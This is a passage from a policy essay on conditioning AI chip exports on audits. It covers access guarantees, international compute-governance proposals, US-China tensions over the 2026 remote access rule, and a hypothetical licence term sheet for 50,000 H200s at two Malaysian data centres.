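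Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access. For chips, a guarantee might fix the terms for five years, list the breaches that end supply and give the buyer a hearing before BIS suspends deliveries. This would reduce buyers' fear of depending on a supplier that later tightens its terms, but it would also slow BIS's response to a new danger. A later administration could still rewrite the regulations. A promise to compensate compliant buyers if Washington cut them off would be more convincing, because breaking the agreement would then cost the government money.

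The two governments also need to settle conflicting demands before they offer a sale. Reuters, quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, blamed "a tangle of requirements on both sides" for holding up approved H200 sales to China.

Penalties address the buyer who accepts the terms and then hides its training. Cheating does not pay as long as

gain from the breach < chance of discovery × value of the supply lost

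If a company would gain $50 million by hiding a training run, and auditors would have a 40% chance of discovering it, the threat of losing future chips will deter the company only if those chips are worth more than $125 million to it. Delivering an order in instalments gives the seller chips to withhold if the buyer breaks the terms, but the buyer has to wait for its full cluster. Overly harsh penalties would scare off honest buyers, who do not want to lose years of supply over a clerical error.

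### Trading chips for oversight of AI development

The terms discussed so far would let outsiders see how companies use their chips. Other proposals would use access to chips or trade to influence how AI is developed. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would certify whole countries, while *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would give members chips and other benefits in return for safety regulation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) would prohibit large training runs. Gomes prefers to keep open-weight models available and build monitoring into the chips that run them, but he also considers restrictions paired with monitored cloud services at subsidised prices.

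| Proposal | Who would join | Who would audit | What outsiders would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | States that meet international oversight standards | A new International AI Organization | Import bans on goods made with AI |
| O'Keefe | The US, its democratic allies and most other states willing to accept the rules | Experts from a central body, and other members | Loss of access to frontier hardware and software |
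| *An International Agreement* | The US and China first, then as many states as possible | Coalition inspectors, alongside US and Chinese intelligence agencies | Export controls, sanctions and disruption of dangerous projects |
| Gomes | Countries and developers that lack compute | A multilateral body with functions like those of the nuclear agency | Little oversight, through informal or offshore suppliers |

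GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* bases country certification on the approach of the international aviation and maritime organisations. The new organisation would check whether a government supervises its AI developers properly, and the government would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have less reason to see commercial secrets. A country that lost its certificate could also lose export markets, a much larger penalty than a delayed chip order. Members could use the same certificates to decide who may buy chips.

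Common standards would be hard to write because national laws are inconsistent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that countries differ on whether a reporting duty names a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. Some also ban AI practices that others allow on conditions. Certifiers could, however, build on an international arrangement in which national accreditation bodies recognise each other's accreditations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses membership of this arrangement as an indicator. Under such an arrangement, BIS could accept audits by a firm that Malaysia's accreditation body had approved.

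O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* relies on the strength of the US and its allies in the supply chain, where they contributed more than 90% of the value in 2024. Ansari cites a similar idea, Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", which would be a non-proliferation treaty for advanced chips. O'Keefe would compensate members with cash, cheap access to AI models or computing capacity reserved for running them. He warns that a country could take shared chips and model weights and then leave. The supplier could prevent this by keeping the hardware in its own data centres, but it could then switch off the service, and the June 2026 directive gave other countries reason to fear this. O'Keefe also accepts that governments may be lenient with their leading companies, or with AI projects of their own.

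The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is much stricter. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval above 10^22 FLOP. About three H100s can reach the lower threshold in 90 days. Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility, at first with inspectors on site. Members could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

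Because the United States would accept the same limits, China would have less reason to call them one-sided. The institute's researchers acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information and that governments are not yet willing to sign. In an ordinary chip sale, these limits would defeat the purpose of a buyer that wanted to train competitive models. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by the researchers' estimate.

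Subsidised cloud services require less of buyers. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. For developers in the other countries, a cheap monitored service might be the best available option. ByteDance has many more alternatives and more reason to protect its secrets. The subsidy would therefore work best for developers who were unlikely to build a large hidden cluster anyway.

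### Sovereignty and hidden access

Many governments do not want foreign officials inspecting companies on their territory. A host government could send its own inspectors and share the results, but it might overlook breaches to protect investment in its data centres. BIS could guard against this by joining a random sample of the visits.

Buyers also fear, as China's internet regulator did in the H20 dispute, that a monitoring device will give a foreign government secret access to their chips. Aarne and Petrie propose having representatives of rival blocs oversee the factories and testing about one in a thousand finished devices in detail. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, there would be a 63% chance that the tests included at least one of them.

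They also suggest that each bloc make the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want an enclosure that its rival could not open. They would not do this for the security processor inside, because its maker could hide a flaw that restricted the other side's chips. This would take years of cooperation between governments that currently distrust each other. Until then, a seller could offer chips that send reports but accept no remote commands, and let the buyer's engineers examine the software.

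Sellers also have objections. Nvidia has argued that American restrictions win customers for Huawei, and a seller that passes customer files to BIS may lose the sale if the files raise concerns there. Standard terms would at least let sellers estimate the cost in advance, and their American competitors would face the same terms.

### China and the remote access rule

On 17 November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the remote access rule and asked for consultations, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. China could make the same complaint about audit terms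 that Washington imposed on a data centre in Johor, though the complaint would be weaker if Malaysia put the terms into its own law.

Beijing also has supplies that the United States needs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. China's suspension of an export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire later in November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. American companies could therefore lose access to materials they depend on if Washington tightens its terms on chips, although Xi chose to be conciliatory when he met Trump in Shenzhen that week.

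The two governments have kept chips and AI safety apart in their talks:

- In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. The US trade representative said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.
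- Later that month the two presidents agreed to create a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.
- In November Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that competition over the technology would not affect this, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

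*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) is the clearest proposal of 2026 to link trade with AI safety. It argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. China's reaction in November suggests that it would answer such pressure with threats of its own. A sale with audits instead offers the buyer chips or compute in return for accepting the conditions.

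An offer would have to include something Beijing wants. The Carnegie Endowment observed in December 2025 that Trump seemed to have received nothing from China for allowing H200 sales. By September 2026, IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* was quoting US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying of the chip offer that the Chinese "haven't really taken it up". Newer chips, chipmaking equipment or rented compute would probably interest Beijing more, but each would do more to strengthen China's AI industry.

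Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, rejects such deals because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He is right that inspectors could not rule out every hidden cluster in China. But they could check the chips at one named data centre, and Washington could stop deliveries if the operator turned inspectors away.

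Beijing might still refuse. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the research firm Trivium, says that China takes AI risk seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem. Offering to open an American data centre to the same inspections might therefore help more than lowering the price of the chips.

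### A term sheet for 50,000 chips

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company wants to buy 50,000 H200s for two sites in Johor. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $1.5 billion. They would draw about 64 MW and could complete a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The sale needs a US licence, and BIS could attach the hypothetical terms below to it. In these terms, "the panel" is a small group appointed by the US and Malaysian governments.

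| Clause | Check | Likeliest failure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lots of 10,000 chips, one each quarter, each following a clean audit | Auditor tests a sample of the previous lot | Company complies only until the last lot arrives | Late or incomplete reports after the fifth lot |
| Chips stay at the two sites | Signal timing and unannounced visits | Chips move to an unlisted building nearby | Chips fall silent after "repairs", or power use drops |
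| Company identifies tenants, their subtenants and all parent companies | Auditor compares random files with payment records | A developer rents through a front company | A new firm with few staff rents thousands of chips |
| Tenants declare runs above 10^25 FLOP before starting | Auditor matches chip-hours to declared jobs | A tenant splits a run among several accounts | Accounts that start together and exchange large amounts of data |
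| An outside evaluator tests each declared model for dangerous capabilities before release | Signed report with the model's digital fingerprint | Developer submits a weaker version | Fingerprint of the model in use does not match |
| Company and affiliates list all their other chips | Auditor compares the list with accounts and electricity bills | An affiliate runs an undeclared site | Large power bills at an address with no listed chips |
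| Job records stay on site, and BIS gets only totals and breaches | Company logs every file the auditor opens | Someone leaks a tenant's information | A competitor knows figures found only in those files |
| Chips accept no remote shutdown command | Malaysian engineers review the software and every update | An update adds such a command | Installed software differs from the reviewed version |
| Terms stay fixed for five years for delivered chips, with compensation if Washington ends supply without a breach | The panel publishes any change | A later US administration overrides the clause | BIS announces new duties for chips already installed |
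| Company has 30 days to correct paperwork, but deliveries stop at once if chips are missing | The panel publishes its decisions | BIS ignores breaches for diplomatic reasons | Repeated missed deadlines without a suspension |

The tenant clause covers subtenants because of a practice Lutnick described in September, in which one company leases a data centre and others pass the access along until it reaches an adversary. The company would have to write the same duties into its rental contracts, because otherwise its tenants could refuse to answer.

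Monitoring would be cheap. Signal timing would cost at most $625,000 a year, and 20 auditors and compliance staff at $150,000 each would add $3 million. Receiving the 50,000 chips in instalments, rather than all on the first day, could cost the company far more, up to $432 million in lost rental income in the first year at $2 per chip per hour. It would lose much less if the instalments arrived as each hall got power. If both sites were ready at once, BIS could allow delivery of the whole order and apply the penalty to the company's next one.

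The safety test is the clause most likely to make tenants train their models elsewhere. The cloud company gets the chips, but its tenants have to submit their models for the test, and a tenant that objects can rent from another data centre in Johor. Malaysia could prevent this by requiring the test at every large site. Until it does, the company should record how many prospective tenants leave after reading the terms, how many chips they wanted and which clause they objected to. BIS would then have direct evidence of how buyers respond to an audit condition, which it cannot get from studying bans.
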